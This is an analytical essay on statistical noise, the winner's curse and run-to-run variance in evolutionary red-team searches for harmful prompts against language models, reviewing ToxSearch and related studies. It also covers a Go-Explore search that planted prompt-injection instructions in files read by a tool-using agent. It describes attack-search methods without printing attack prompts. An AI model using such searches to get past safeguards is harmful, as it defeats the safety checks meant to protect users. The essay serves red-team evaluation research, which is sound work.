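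Other methods use implicit averaging instead of repeating trials. They keep a larger population and assume that similar solutions have similar fitness, so each solution's score also gives information about its neighbours. Deep-Grid, a variant of MAP-Elites, stores many solutions in each cell and lets a newcomer replace any of them, even one with a higher score. A lucky solution therefore can't keep its place for long, and solutions that repeatedly do well leave more descendants. But the same rule can discard a solution that is actually good, so Deep-Grid has trouble converging on the best ones. The assumption that similar solutions have similar fitness also seems less safe for prompts than for robot controllers, because a small change in wording may turn compliance into refusal.

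A search can also re-evaluate its archive. Flageat and Cully's Archive-sampling empties the archive in every generation, tests each solution once more and puts it back according to its updated average. Lucky solutions soon drop out, and each cell keeps a reserve so that unlucky ones can be tested again. The number of extra queries grows with the archive, and one with 100 cells and eight prompts in each would need 800 per generation before the search tried anything new. A new prompt with one lucky trial can also still displace one that has done well in twenty. A second version prevents this by giving each new prompt as many trials as the median solution in the archive has had, but this number rises throughout the run, so testing new prompts takes more and more queries.

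Flageat and colleagues' 2025 method, Extract-ME, limits retesting of solutions already in the archive to a fixed quarter of each generation's evaluations. If a generation has 128 evaluations, 96 go to new solutions and 32 to old ones. The program picks the old ones at random, with a preference for those ranked highest in their cells, and temporarily removes them from the archive. It then tests old and new solutions in parallel, and each old solution returns with an estimate based on all its trials so far. On standard benchmarks, Extract-ME matched or beat the best earlier method for each task, whereas the earlier methods did well on some tasks and badly on others.

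In a red-team run with 2,000 queries, this rule would leave 1,500 for new prompts and 500 for archived ones. It seems a sensible default, but it was designed for simulated robots, and language models may need a different split. Prompts that enter the archive in the last few generations will still have had only one trial.

### What corrected scores reveal

To compare such methods fairly, Flageat and Cully don't use the scores that the search recorded. They test every solution in the final archive another 512 times, take the median fitness and behaviour, and build a *corrected archive* from those values. The extra tests don't count towards the search budget because they only measure the result. The usual summary of an archive is its QD-score, the sum of the fitness scores of its solutions. The *QD-score loss* is the share of this sum that disappears after correction:

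$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{recorded QD-score}-\text{corrected QD-score}}{\text{recorded QD-score}}.$$

In the worked example, the recorded QD-score is 115, one point for each archived prompt. The prompts' success probabilities add up to 17.75, so the loss is 85%. This calculation uses means, which suit a judge that returns 0 or 1 better than medians do. The median would be 1 for a prompt that works 51% of the time and 0 for one that works 49% of the time.

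Flageat and Cully ran each algorithm ten times at each of several budgets on the four robot tasks. Ordinary MAP-Elites had the worst losses overall. In one walking task, its corrected QD-score was lower than that of the version that used random solutions. Deep-Grid did best on three tasks, and the two methods that re-evaluate the archive did best on the hardest task, which used a four-legged robot in three dimensions.

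Fixed re-sampling did surprisingly badly. At the smallest budget it did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites, which ignores noise, and on two tasks its archives were also smaller. Flageat and Cully think it converged too early because it required reliable solutions from the start. A controller that has just begun to walk will often fall over, so its average over several trials is poor and the search discards it, even though an altered copy might have walked well. They conclude that the search should let uncertain solutions into the archive and test them again later.

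The same could happen in red-teaming. A prompt that works one time in five may be a useful parent, but a search that requires three successes in three tries would reject it more than 99% of the time. This is a reason to apply strict rules to the prompts that a tester reports but not to the prompts that the search uses as parents.

In some archives, the user also has to choose between high average performance and consistency, a trade-off that *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) examines. For example, a fast robot may fall more often than a slow one. With a yes-or-no judge, a prompt's fitness involves no such choice, because the success probability $q$ also determines the variance, $q(1-q)$. With a graded judge, a tester might have to choose between a prompt that always causes mild harm and one that occasionally causes severe harm.

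### Repairing a finished archive

Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call an archive full of overestimated solutions "illusory" and propose a way to repair it after the search. Their algorithm, ARIA, first tests each solution many times to find the cell where it belongs on average. It then makes many slightly altered copies, ranks those whose behaviour falls in that cell above the rest, and moves the solution towards the highest-ranked copies. After repeating this for every solution, it fills the empty cells by adapting solutions from neighbouring cells. On three tasks, ARIA improved the quality and coverage of the archives it started from by at least 50%.

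The ARIA repair method needs about ten times as many evaluations as other methods, which is partly why Flageat and colleagues left it out of their 2025 comparison. It works by adding small random numbers to a solution's parameters, and this step has no exact equivalent for text. Because ARIA changes the solutions, a repaired red-team archive would contain new prompts and wouldn't show how well the original ones worked. A tester who only wants an accurate account of a finished run can re-test its prompts without changing them.

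### The case against re-testing during the search

Researchers disagree about whether a search should re-evaluate its elites. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved that repeated evaluation can do great harm. They studied LeadingOnes, a standard test problem in which a solution is a string of $n$ zeros and ones and its fitness is the number of ones before the first zero. The algorithm keeps one parent, creates one child by flipping random bits, and replaces the parent if the child's score is at least as high. In the simplest version of the noise, with probability $p$, the program scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped instead of the string itself.

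If the algorithm scores the parent afresh before each comparison, it is efficient only while $p$ is at most of the order of $(\log n)/n^2$, which is well below 1% for a string of 100 bits. If it scores the parent once and keeps the result, the expected number of steps is at most

$$\frac{(1+p)\,n^2}{(1-p)^2}$$

plus a small term that doesn't depend on $n$. Even at $p=0.5$ this is only six times the bound without noise.

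Each time a good parent is re-evaluated, noise can make it score far below its true fitness. For example, if fitness is the number of leading ones, a string that begins with 90 ones appears to have a fitness of 2 when noise flips the third bit, and a much worse child can then replace it. A stored score that is too high does less damage, because it only delays the search until a child really reaches that level.

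This result weakens the case for constant re-testing, but it only partly applies to red-teaming. The algorithm that Antipov and Doerr criticise replaces the old score with a single new one, while Archive-sampling and Extract-ME average all the scores, so one unlucky trial matters less. Their argument also assumes that mutation changes fitness more than noise does, which may be false for a prompt whose rewordings all have about the same success probability. If the judge returns only 0 or 1, a lucky prompt already has the maximum score, so no child can score higher. Most importantly, they measured how quickly the algorithm finds the best solution. A search can find good prompts efficiently and still overstate how well they work because their scores are inflated.

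### Evidence from language-model systems

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, ran into this problem while using evolutionary search to design code-writing pipelines. In these pipelines, one small language model writes a program, the computer runs it, and a second model tries to fix any errors. The search had a population of 20 pipelines and scored each once per generation on 25 programming problems. McAndrews then tested the winners on the full benchmark of 164 problems.

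On its first full test, the best pipeline solved 106 problems. Over five runs it averaged 98.2, a drop of 7%. McAndrews concludes that scoring each pipeline only once "selects lucky genomes" over good ones. But three hand-designed systems that the search hadn't selected also fell, by 5% to 7%:

| System | Single run | Mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no pipeline | 82 | 76.6 |
| Hand-designed, one model | 99 | 94.0 |
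| Hand-designed, two models | 101 | 93.6 |
| Winner of the search | 106 | 98.2 |

Evolutionary selection can't explain the drops in the first three rows. If single runs were as likely to be too low as too high, all four would drop only one time in 16. McAndrews may have picked good single runs without meaning to, or conditions may have changed between the tests.

The winning pipeline's score during the search is better evidence of the winner's curse. The pipeline solved 21 of the 25 search problems (84%) but averaged only 60% on the full benchmark. McAndrews balanced the 25 problems for difficulty, so a pipeline with a 60% success rate should have solved about 15. If the problems are independent, the standard deviation is about 2.4 problems, so 21 is roughly two and a half standard deviations above the expected 15. The luckiest of 100 equally good pipelines would be expected to score about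 that high. Easier problems could still explain some of the gap.

McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs for each pipeline or setting the temperature to zero. However, his one search at temperature zero produced the weakest of the three winners, which averaged 89.8 when he tested it at its normal temperatures. A single search is weak evidence, but a search for prompts at temperature zero could also produce a weaker winner.

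Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a similar experience with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they used it to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The validation error fell sharply early in the run, but they believe much of this drop came from "climbing randomness". A probe's error depends partly on the random seed that sets its starting weights, and the search had found designs with lucky seeds. The final designs improved less on separate test data than on the validation data.

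The team responded by training each design from several random seeds before scoring it. To decide whether this was worth the extra computing power, they simulated a simplified search in which each new program brought a random improvement, measured with random noise. A red-team tester could run a similar simulation before a run, since it takes little computing power, and use success probabilities from a small pilot to estimate how many lucky prompts to expect from different numbers of trials.

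Kramár and colleagues also measured how much selecting a lucky seed lowers a probe's error. They trained each kind of probe from 100 random seeds, chose the seed with the lowest validation error and reported its error on the test data. For the probe that benefited most, the test error was 0.076 for the median seed and 0.045 for the chosen one. The seed that did best on the test data had an error of 0.022, but reporting that figure would have reintroduced the winner's curse, because the same data would have been used both to select the seed and to measure its error.

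In another experiment, researchers gave an attacker model up to ten turns to get past a target's defences and let it see after each turn whether it had succeeded. They ran this 20 times on each of 100 harmful requests. From the share of first turns that succeeded, they calculated how often at least one of several independent first attempts would succeed. For every number of turns above one, this calculated rate, averaged over the requests, was higher than the actual success rate of the attacker that learned from feedback over the same number of turns. More turns produced more successes, but only because they provided more tries. Testers need to make the same comparison for an evolutionary search before they can credit its later successes to evolution.

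### Cheap scores for the search, fresh re-tests for the report

The evidence supports using scores from few trials to guide the search but reporting only the results of fresh re-tests. During the search, one trial per prompt is usually enough, though perhaps a quarter of the budget should go to re-testing prompts already in the archive. When the search ends, the tester should finalise the list of prompts to report and then send each one again.

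The trials that screened the archive can't also provide this measurement, because they helped to choose the prompts. In the worked example, about 15 prompts pass the two-in-three rule. Their success rate will average 85% in the three screening trials but only 76% in fresh re-tests. Re-testing each prompt ten times takes 150 queries, so screening and re-testing take 495 in total, or about a quarter of what the search used. The tester then has to report the results for all 15 prompts, including any weak one that passed the screening. Dropping the prompts that did badly and averaging the rest would be another round of selection, and the reported rate would again be too high.

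## How much repeated red-team searches differ

Retesting the prompts from one run measures how well they work, but researchers have to repeat the whole search to learn what another run would find. One run can take most of a day, so even careful studies rarely include more than ten runs. In existing studies, two runs of the same method often differ about as much as two different methods do. The specific failures found seem to vary more between runs than the total number of failures does.

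### Five random seeds

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that could read and write files, run commands, use email and browse the web. The researchers planted malicious instructions in some of the files, an attack called prompt injection, and searched for interactions in which the agent would obey them.

The search method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of situations the agent has reached. It returns to one it has seldom visited, changes the actions that led there, and stores any new situation that results. It closely resembles evolutionary search, except that it keeps situations because they are new rather than because they score well.

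The program therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a situation is new. Bhatt and colleagues compared two. One looked only at the names of the tools the agent had used, and the other also looked at the tools' inputs and outputs and the latest user messages. Each rule got five runs of 90 seconds, with these numbers of findings:

| Random seed | Tool names only | Full description |
|---|---|---|
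| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Bhatt and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.3 and 6.0, though the formula that gives 1.3 for the first gives 6.5 for the second. They conclude that the random seed matters more than the rule and put the effect of the seed at "8×", but that figure is 16 divided by 2, which compares the two rules on the same seed. They also describe 16 as up to eight times the five-seed mean of 4.6, when it is 3.5 times that mean.

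The data still support a version of their conclusion. Without seed 42, both rules average exactly 1.75 findings, so the fuller description's whole advantage comes from that one run.

Bhatt and colleagues also suggest that the average settles after three or four seeds. In the table's order, the running mean for the full description is 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6, which does seem to level off. If seed 42 had come last, the running mean would have been 0, 0.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 4.6. It would have seemed settled after four seeds, then more than doubled with the fifth. The researchers acknowledge that they looked at only one ordering, and they recommend that others check stability in their own set-up.

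Bhatt and colleagues ran almost all their other experiments with seed 42 alone. In one, they added bonus rewards for behaviour that resembled a real attack, and the number of findings fell from 16 to 1. They call this a 94% collapse and advise against such rewards. But the other four runs without the bonus averaged 1.75 findings, so the 16 is the outlier and a single finding is unremarkable. The comparisons of guardrails, targeted prompts and teams of agents also mostly rest on one run per condition, which Bhatt and colleagues list as a limitation.

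Most of the findings were also false alarms. The detector reports a finding whenever an episode matches a suspicious pattern. A *verified attack* required a planted instruction, a dangerous operation immediately after it, and proof that the operation succeeded. By that standard, 70% to 90% of findings were false. The comparison of seeds includes only findings, and if the same error rate applies, an average of 4.6 findings corresponds to about 0.5 to 1.4 real attacks. The largest number in the table, 16, may reflect a burst of false alarms, because another experiment lists a run with the same rule, time limit, seed and number of findings, and none of those findings was a verified attack.

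### One seed, several results

Results from Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the random seed controlled little, although they attribute the spread to it. They ran the simple tool-names search from seed 42 several times, for different purposes. Three 60-second runs produced 7, 0 and 0 findings. A fourth 60-second run, part of a mixed team, produced 14. A 180-second run produced none, and the agent never used a tool. Some settings may have differed between these experiments, but the first three runs were meant to be identical.

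The spread within one seed is therefore nearly as wide as the spread between seeds, as one would expect with a hosted target, sampled answers and a time-limited search. "Variance between runs" would be a better name for what the paper measures. The distinction affects the paper's claim that seed selection matters more than tuning the algorithm, because choosing a good seed can't help if the same seed gives 7 findings in one run and none in the next.

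### Pooling many short runs

In another experiment, Bhatt and colleagues pooled the results of up to 100 agents, each searching for 60 seconds from a different seed. Without a guardrail, 20 agents found four types of attack. Increasing the number of agents to 100 added no new types, although the number of verified attacks kept rising, to 54. With a guardrail that blocked suspicious text, the agents found only one type, regardless of how many were pooled.

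A hundred agents found 54 attacks between them, so a single short run provides very little evidence about this target. The list of attack types was much more consistent. Pooled runs may therefore be reproducible even when single runs aren't, as long as the claim is about attack types and not prompts.

More than four types may exist, even though the count levelled off. The detector recognizes only a short list of types, so the count had to stop rising eventually. Rare types are also easy to miss. If a type turns up in 1% of runs, 20 agents will miss it 82% of the time and 100 agents will miss it 37% of the time. Dividing the 100 agents into five groups of 20 would have shown whether each group found the same four types.

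### Ten runs of an evolutionary search

The best evidence on evolutionary red-teaming itself comes from the *Incremental Speciation* experiments of November 2026. Shelar and Desell ran each of five configurations ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. Four configurations grouped similar prompts into species, each pairing one of two similarity measures with one of two grouping rules. The fifth was the original ToxSearch, which has no species.

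One measure of similarity, *embedding*, turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. The other, *entailment*, uses a language model trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, and treats two prompts as similar if the model predicts that each implies the other. Under the *leader* rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close to that species' best member. Under the *density* rule, a prompt joins if it is close to suitable neighbours in the species, so a chain of neighbours can place two prompts with little in common in the same species.

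The main measure of success was the average fitness of a run's 50 best prompts. These are the medians over ten runs:

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Top-50 fitness | Number of species | Share of grouped prompts in the largest species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embedding | Density | 0.80 | 55 | 21% |
| Entailment | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Entailment | Density | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
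| No species | None | 0.60 | – | – |

Shelar and Desell estimate the density rule's advantage over the leader rule at 0.050 with embedding (95% bootstrap interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with entailment (−0.004 to 0.315). These appear to be differences between means, which would explain why they don't match the medians in the table. Both intervals include zero, and Shelar and Desell say they can't rank the two rules.

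The intervals also give a rough idea of how much single runs differ. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error of the first difference is about 0.084. If both configurations vary equally and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, then

$$0.084 \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma \approx 0.19.$$

The second interval gives 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs of the same configuration therefore typically differ by about as much as the medians of the best and worst configurations, which are 0.20 apart.

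Random variation in single answers can explain little of the difference between runs. Even if each score had an independent error of 0.3, the average of 50 scores would have an error of only about 0.04. Most of the difference must come from how each search unfolds, since one run finds a productive family of prompts early and breeds from it while another never finds it.

The configurations differed much more clearly in population structure than in fitness. With entailment and the density rule, four of the ten runs put every grouped prompt into a single species. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the number of species depends on the grouping rule. Before the ten-run comparison, Shelar and Desell applied all four combinations to the same 3,139 prompts and got 356, 167, 463 and 10 species. A difference in species numbers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the searches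 found different things.

Their analysis of topics is more informative because it doesn't rely on the species alone. They traced high-scoring prompts back to the starting prompts they descended from, and checked the topics with a second embedding model and by hand. With embedding and the density rule, 21 species, apparently counted across all ten runs, had a best score above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With entailment and the density rule, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics and 34 of them descended from one starting prompt, because the search had mostly found one productive topic and reworded it.

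When the diversity of the 50 best prompts is measured with that second embedding model, both intervals for the difference between the rules again include zero. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting fitness, diversity, population structure and topic coverage separately. This seems right, because two configurations tied for the highest fitness but produced such different populations.

### What the ten runs sampled

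All 50 runs began with the same 50 prompts, which Shelar and Desell had drawn once from four public datasets. The ten runs of each configuration therefore differ in the choice of parents, the mutating model's rewrites and the target's answers, but not in the starting prompts, so the intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about searches in general. The topic results also depend on these 50 prompts, because a search is unlikely to go far into topics that none of them mention.

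The runs also tested only one target, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used the same model for mutation. The judge was OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest, another name that can refer to different models over time. Shelar and Desell note this and treat the scores as fixed for the period of the experiment. Forty runs of 18 to 22 hours add up to about 800 hours, so the experiment may have taken about a month if it ran on a single GPU. If the judge changed during that time, the change could explain some of the difference between runs, or even between configurations. Shelar and Desell list a fixed judge version and several starting populations as future work.

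### A comparison that changed direction

The same team has compared its search with and without species three times in one year. In January 2026, Shelar and Desell reported a peak toxicity of 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, from five runs of each. Each figure is the highest value reached in any of the five runs, and they gave no interval or test for the difference. A maximum is a poor way to compare random searches because it depends on a single prompt in a single run, tends to rise with the number of runs, and is the kind of score that selection inflates.

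In June, Shelar and Desell repeated the comparison with seven runs of each method and about 1,000 evaluations per run. This time the search without species had the higher median peak, but the difference in peaks wasn't statistically significant. The reported effect size corresponds to the search without species reaching the higher peak in 38 of the 49 possible pairings of one run from each method, and the lower peak in the other 11. The June paper also added up the best score so far over the course of each run, and by that measure the search with species was significantly worse.

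In November, the search without species had the lowest median of the five configurations. But the fitness measure had changed from toxicity to a score for illicit content, and the species worked differently too.

These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the budgets and other settings also differed. The January experiment limited both methods to 50 generations, which may not mean the same number of prompts. Still, someone who had read only the January paper would have expected species to give a large and dependable advantage, and the June experiment found no such advantage. The January paper gave no measure of spread across its five runs per method, so that reader couldn't have judged how dependable the advantage was.

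The June paper also contains an example of an incidental setting that changes the outcome. Shelar and Desell ran the search with species on one processor, with two parallel workers and with four, using the same algorithm and budget of 1,000 evaluations each time.

| Execution | Final number of species in each of seven runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 19, 26, 34, 16, 14, 23, 19 | 21.6 |
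| Two workers | 20, 24, 14, 11, 30, 4, 14 | 16.7 |
| Four workers | 40, 27, 43, 40, 48, 27, 52 | 39.6 |

Four workers produced nearly twice as many species as one processor, a statistically significant difference. This is probably because the workers breed new prompts independently and a central program merges them in batches, which changes the order in which prompts enter the population. The best toxicity score didn't differ detectably. A second team that reran this search on more GPUs to save time might therefore reproduce the best score but fail to reproduce the number of species.

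The table also illustrates the spread within one condition. With two workers, one run ended with 4 species and another with 30.

### What recent studies report

The next table lists what six recent studies report about their runs. "None stated" means the paper doesn't mention any, though the researchers may have done some.

| Study | Runs per configuration | Held the same between runs | Spread or interval | Target | Judge | Re-tests of findings |
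|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelar and Desell, *ToxSearch* | 10 | 100 starting prompts | Tests and intervals for mutation operators | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 3-bit weights | Perspective API, no version | One test on each of six other models |
| Shelar and Desell, January 2026 | 5 | Not clear | None for peak toxicity | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, precision not given | Perspective API, no version | None stated |
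| Shelar and Desell, June 2026 | 7 | 100 starting prompts | Rank tests and effect sizes | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 8-bit weights | Perspective API, no version | None stated |
| Shelar and Desell, November 2026 | 10 | 50 starting prompts | Bootstrap intervals | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 8-bit weights | Moderation model under a changeable name | None stated |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 5 in one experiment, mostly 1 elsewhere | Planted files | Standard deviations in that experiment | GPT-4o-mini, dated version | Pattern rules | None stated |
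| *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* | No repeats stated | Fixed random state | None stated | Three hosted models without dates, one open model | Refusal-phrase rules | None stated |

Four of the six entries in the table come from one pair of researchers, so the table isn't a survey of the field. The pair's reporting has clearly improved. In January they gave maxima without explaining them, and in November they gave intervals.

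None of the six studies reports re-testing its findings on the original target, and this can affect other conclusions. For ToxSearch, Shelar and Desell collected 437 successful prompts from all ten runs, keeping the highest score when the same text appeared more than once. They then sent each prompt once to six other models, where average toxicity was 30% to 54% lower than on the original target. They interpret this as prompts losing strength when they move to a new model.

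But the prompts appear to have been selected using the same scores that are reported for the original target. None of these scores is below 0.28, and they vary only about half as much as the scores on the other models. If the prompts were selected this way, some of the drop would probably have appeared even if the original target had answered them again. Scoring one new answer from it to each of the 437 prompts would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of changing models.

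The original ToxSearch study used a heavily compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with about 3 bits per weight, while the June and November 2026 studies used 8 bits. A change in precision can shift success rates, so the results are not necessarily directly comparable, even though the model name is the same.

Studies that start every run from the same prompts get repeated measurements of those prompts without extra queries, because the target answers them again in each run. The June experiments produced seven answers to each of 100 starting prompts, and Shelar and Desell averaged them to calibrate their measure of similarity. The spread of the seven answers' scores would also estimate how noisy fitness is. It probably understates the noise for evolved prompts, because most starting prompts score close to zero.

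### When two runs have found the same failure

Runs can have matching scores even if they find different failures. To compare the failures, a tester has to define when two prompts count as the same, and there are at least four reasonable definitions.

The strictest test of whether two runs found the same failure is identical text. A program can check this without judgement, but the test misses almost all the matches of interest, because independent runs will rarely produce the same sentence and a changed comma would count as a new failure.

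A looser definition counts two prompts as the same if they belong to the same semantic cluster, a group of prompts with similar meanings. Under this definition, two runs could share no clusters or all of them, depending on the similarity threshold the tester chooses. Shelar and Desell tried a range of thresholds on their collection of 3,139 prompts. Using embeddings and one version of the density rule, they got 237 clusters at a maximum distance of 0.05, 167 at 0.10, 83 at 0.15, 20 at 0.20, and a single cluster containing every prompt at 0.30.

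Clusters can also mix unrelated prompts. With entailment and the density rule, 81% of the grouped prompts in that collection were off-topic for their cluster, compared with 2% for embedding. Much of this happens because the rule links prompts in chains. A prompt about email scams may resemble one about passwords, which resembles one about medical records, and the rule then puts all three in one cluster.

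Testers can also compare searches by harm category, such as fraud or hate speech. This suits a report about risks, since a company may care mainly about whether its model helps with fraud at all. But the categories are broad, and a judge assigns them. Wang and colleagues, who train attacker models instead of evolving prompts, sort attacks into 14 harm categories and 11 attack styles. Their judge picks the harm category from both the prompt and the target's answer, so the same prompt can change category when the target answers differently. They labeled style with a small language model in some experiments and GPT-4.1 in others, and the two models may not always agree.

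For a developer, the most useful definition is probably that two prompts are the same attack if they work for the same reason, because one repair should then stop both. This is also the hardest definition to apply, since nobody can tell from the text of two prompts, however similar or different they look, whether they exploit the same weakness. A developer can test this directly by training the model to resist one group of prompts and checking whether the other group stops working. But that is expensive, and the result can be misleading if the training makes the model refuse more requests of every kind.

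### Measuring the overlap

Once the tester has chosen a definition, the *Jaccard overlap* measures how far two runs agree. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of failures that the two runs found, it is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

It is 0 if the runs share nothing and 1 if they found exactly the same failures. Suppose two runs each report four prompts:

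| Run | Prompt | Cluster | Harm category | Attack style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | I | Fraud | Role play |
| A | 2 | I | Fraud | Role play |
| A | 3 | II | Hacking | Role play |
| A | 4 | III | Privacy | Hypothetical |
| B | 5 | I | Fraud | Role play |
| B | 6 | IV | Hacking | Misspelling |
| B | 7 | V | Privacy | Misspelling |
| B | 8 | VI | Hate speech | Misspelling |

No two prompts have the same text, so the overlap by text is 0 out of 8. The runs share one of six clusters (0.17), three of four harm categories (0.75), and, if attack style is used as a proxy for the mechanism, one of three mechanisms (0.33). Depending on the measure, one team could truthfully report that the second run reproduced most of the failures, and another that it reproduced none.

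A high overlap may also mean little if the categories are broad. Suppose there are ten harm categories and each run hits eight of them at random. Two runs will share 6.4 categories on average and cover 9.6 between them, for an overlap of about 0.67. The tester should compare the measured overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

With some archives, repeated runs will almost automatically agree on which cells they fill. The search in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* combines six attack strategies with six ways of encoding the text, which gives 36 pairs. It tests about 900 prompts, or 25 for each pair. The grid also sorts prompts by length, so it has 216 cells, and the paper reports 36 as filled. A second run would almost certainly try the same pairs, whatever the target's weaknesses were. For one target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy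 reached the same best score, 0.4, which the judge assigns to ambiguous answers. Only a higher score can replace a stored prompt, so most cells would keep the first prompt to reach 0.4. Two runs might therefore fill the same cells with completely different prompts. A tester can avoid counting such cells as agreement by including only those whose prompts still work when re-tested.

A low overlap, on the other hand, doesn't mean that the findings are false. Suppose the target has a fixed set of failures and each run finds any one of them with probability $d$, independently. The share that both runs find is $d^2$, and the share that at least one finds is $2d-d^2$, so the expected overlap is roughly

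$$J \approx \frac{d^2}{2d-d^2} = \frac{d}{2-d}.$$

If each run finds half of the failures, the overlap is only 0.33. If each finds a fifth, it is 0.11, even though every finding is real. Inverting the formula gives $d = 2J/(1+J)$, so an overlap of 0.33 suggests that each run found about half of what this search can find and that the two together found about three quarters. These estimates are usually too high because some failures are easier to find than others. Both runs tend to find the easy ones, which raises the overlap, and the hard ones that neither run finds aren't counted.

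The strongest findings in the November experiments seem to overlap very little between runs. If the 21 species above 0.9 do come from all ten runs, they cover 20 topics, so at most one of the 45 possible pairs of runs shared a topic. For comparison, drawing 21 topics at random from the 50 starting prompts would give about 17 different ones. The most toxic species in the June experiments, which pooled 21 runs, also showed little repetition of themes. The cut-off explains part of this, since a topic that scores 0.91 in one run and 0.89 in another counts as a disagreement. Lowering the cut-off, or testing each run's best topics on fresh answers, would probably reveal more agreement.

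A team may closely reproduce another team's attack success rate and still end up with a different list of failures to fix, because gains and losses can cancel in a total, as in the program search by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues.

### Agreement that comes from the mutating model

Two runs can also agree because of the mutating model they usually share. A language model that repeatedly rewrites text is likely to favor certain phrasings and themes. If five runs all end in role play, the target may be weak against role play, or the mutating model may write a lot of it.

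The mutating model also limits what the search can find. It is often safety-trained itself and may refuse to write some prompts. In the ToxSearch experiments, the share of invalid outputs ranged from 0% for one operator to 56% for another. Shelar and Desell count refusals, outputs that weren't questions and other failures to follow instructions as invalid, and they attribute much of the problem to the mutating model's safety training. If this model always refuses a topic, that topic will be missing from all ten runs, and a reader could mistake the agreement between runs for evidence that the target is safe.

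This influence is easy to see in program evolution because the scoring can be exact. Hoppe, Röhrig-Zöllner and Knechtges (2026), in *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that choose the order in which to combine a network of number arrays. A bad order can need far more arithmetic than a good one. A computer can count the operations for any order without carrying them out, so the score has almost no noise, except that a program gets zero if it runs for more than ten minutes.

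Hoppe and colleagues tried several open-weight models as the mutating model on this problem. Only OpenAI's models led to a program that beat the standard method on average, and the 20-billion-parameter model did better than the 120-billion-parameter one. That surprising order could be luck. The problem and the scoring stayed the same throughout, so the differences in the results came from the mutating models or from chance in the search.

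A team can test whether similar failures across runs come from the mutating model's habits or the target's weaknesses by running each of two mutating models several times against each of two targets. If runs with the same mutating model find similar failures on both targets, while runs with different mutating models find different failures on the same target, the similarity probably reflects the mutating model's habits. If the same failures instead appear on a target when the mutating model changes, they are much more likely to be real weaknesses of that target. All four ToxSearch studies used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as both the mutating model and the target, so even many runs of that setup can't separate the two explanations.

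## How many runs are needed and how to compare methods

Runs of the same search differ so much that comparing two methods requires several runs of each. The number needed depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Some experiments have so few runs that their statistical test can't detect any difference, however large.

### What a few runs can show

The Mann-Whitney U test, a common way to compare random algorithms, ranks the results of both methods together and checks whether one method's results tend to rank higher. Suppose methods A and B get three runs each and are in fact equally good. A's three results can then fall among the six places in 20 equally likely ways. A takes the top three places in one of these and the bottom three in another, so even a perfect separation has a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With $n$ runs of each method,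 the smallest possible p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

Each run of A is paired with each run of B, and the last column of the table gives the share of these pairs that one method has to win for a p-value below 0.05.

| Runs per method | Smallest p-value | Share of pairings to win |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Not possible |
| 5 | 0.008 | 92% |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 77% |
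| 30 | practically 0 | 65% |

Small experiments have been a problem for years in software fuzzing, which uses random search to find inputs that crash a program. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences. Of these, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Another 15% used the Mann-Whitney test with five runs or fewer.

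Schloegel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical fuzzers, one with coverage scores of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 and the other with 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. Hardly anyone would attribute that gap to chance, but the test uses only the ranks and returns a p-value of 0.10. A t-test would find the gap significant, but it assumes roughly normal results, and three runs are too few to check that. The researchers recommend permutation or bootstrap tests instead. An exact permutation test recalculates the difference for every way of assigning the results to the methods, but with three runs each there are only 20 arrangements, so the minimum p-value is still 0.10. They also recommend at least ten runs, which does solve the problem.

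Comparing several methods requires more runs. Five configurations make ten pairs, so Bonferroni's correction, the simplest for multiple tests, lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Five runs per configuration are too few to reach that threshold.

Even ten runs may be too few to rank methods reliably. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) compared fuzzer rankings from the first few runs of an experiment with rankings from all 30. AFL and FairFuzz clearly outperformed AFLFast after ten runs, but all three performed equally well after 30.

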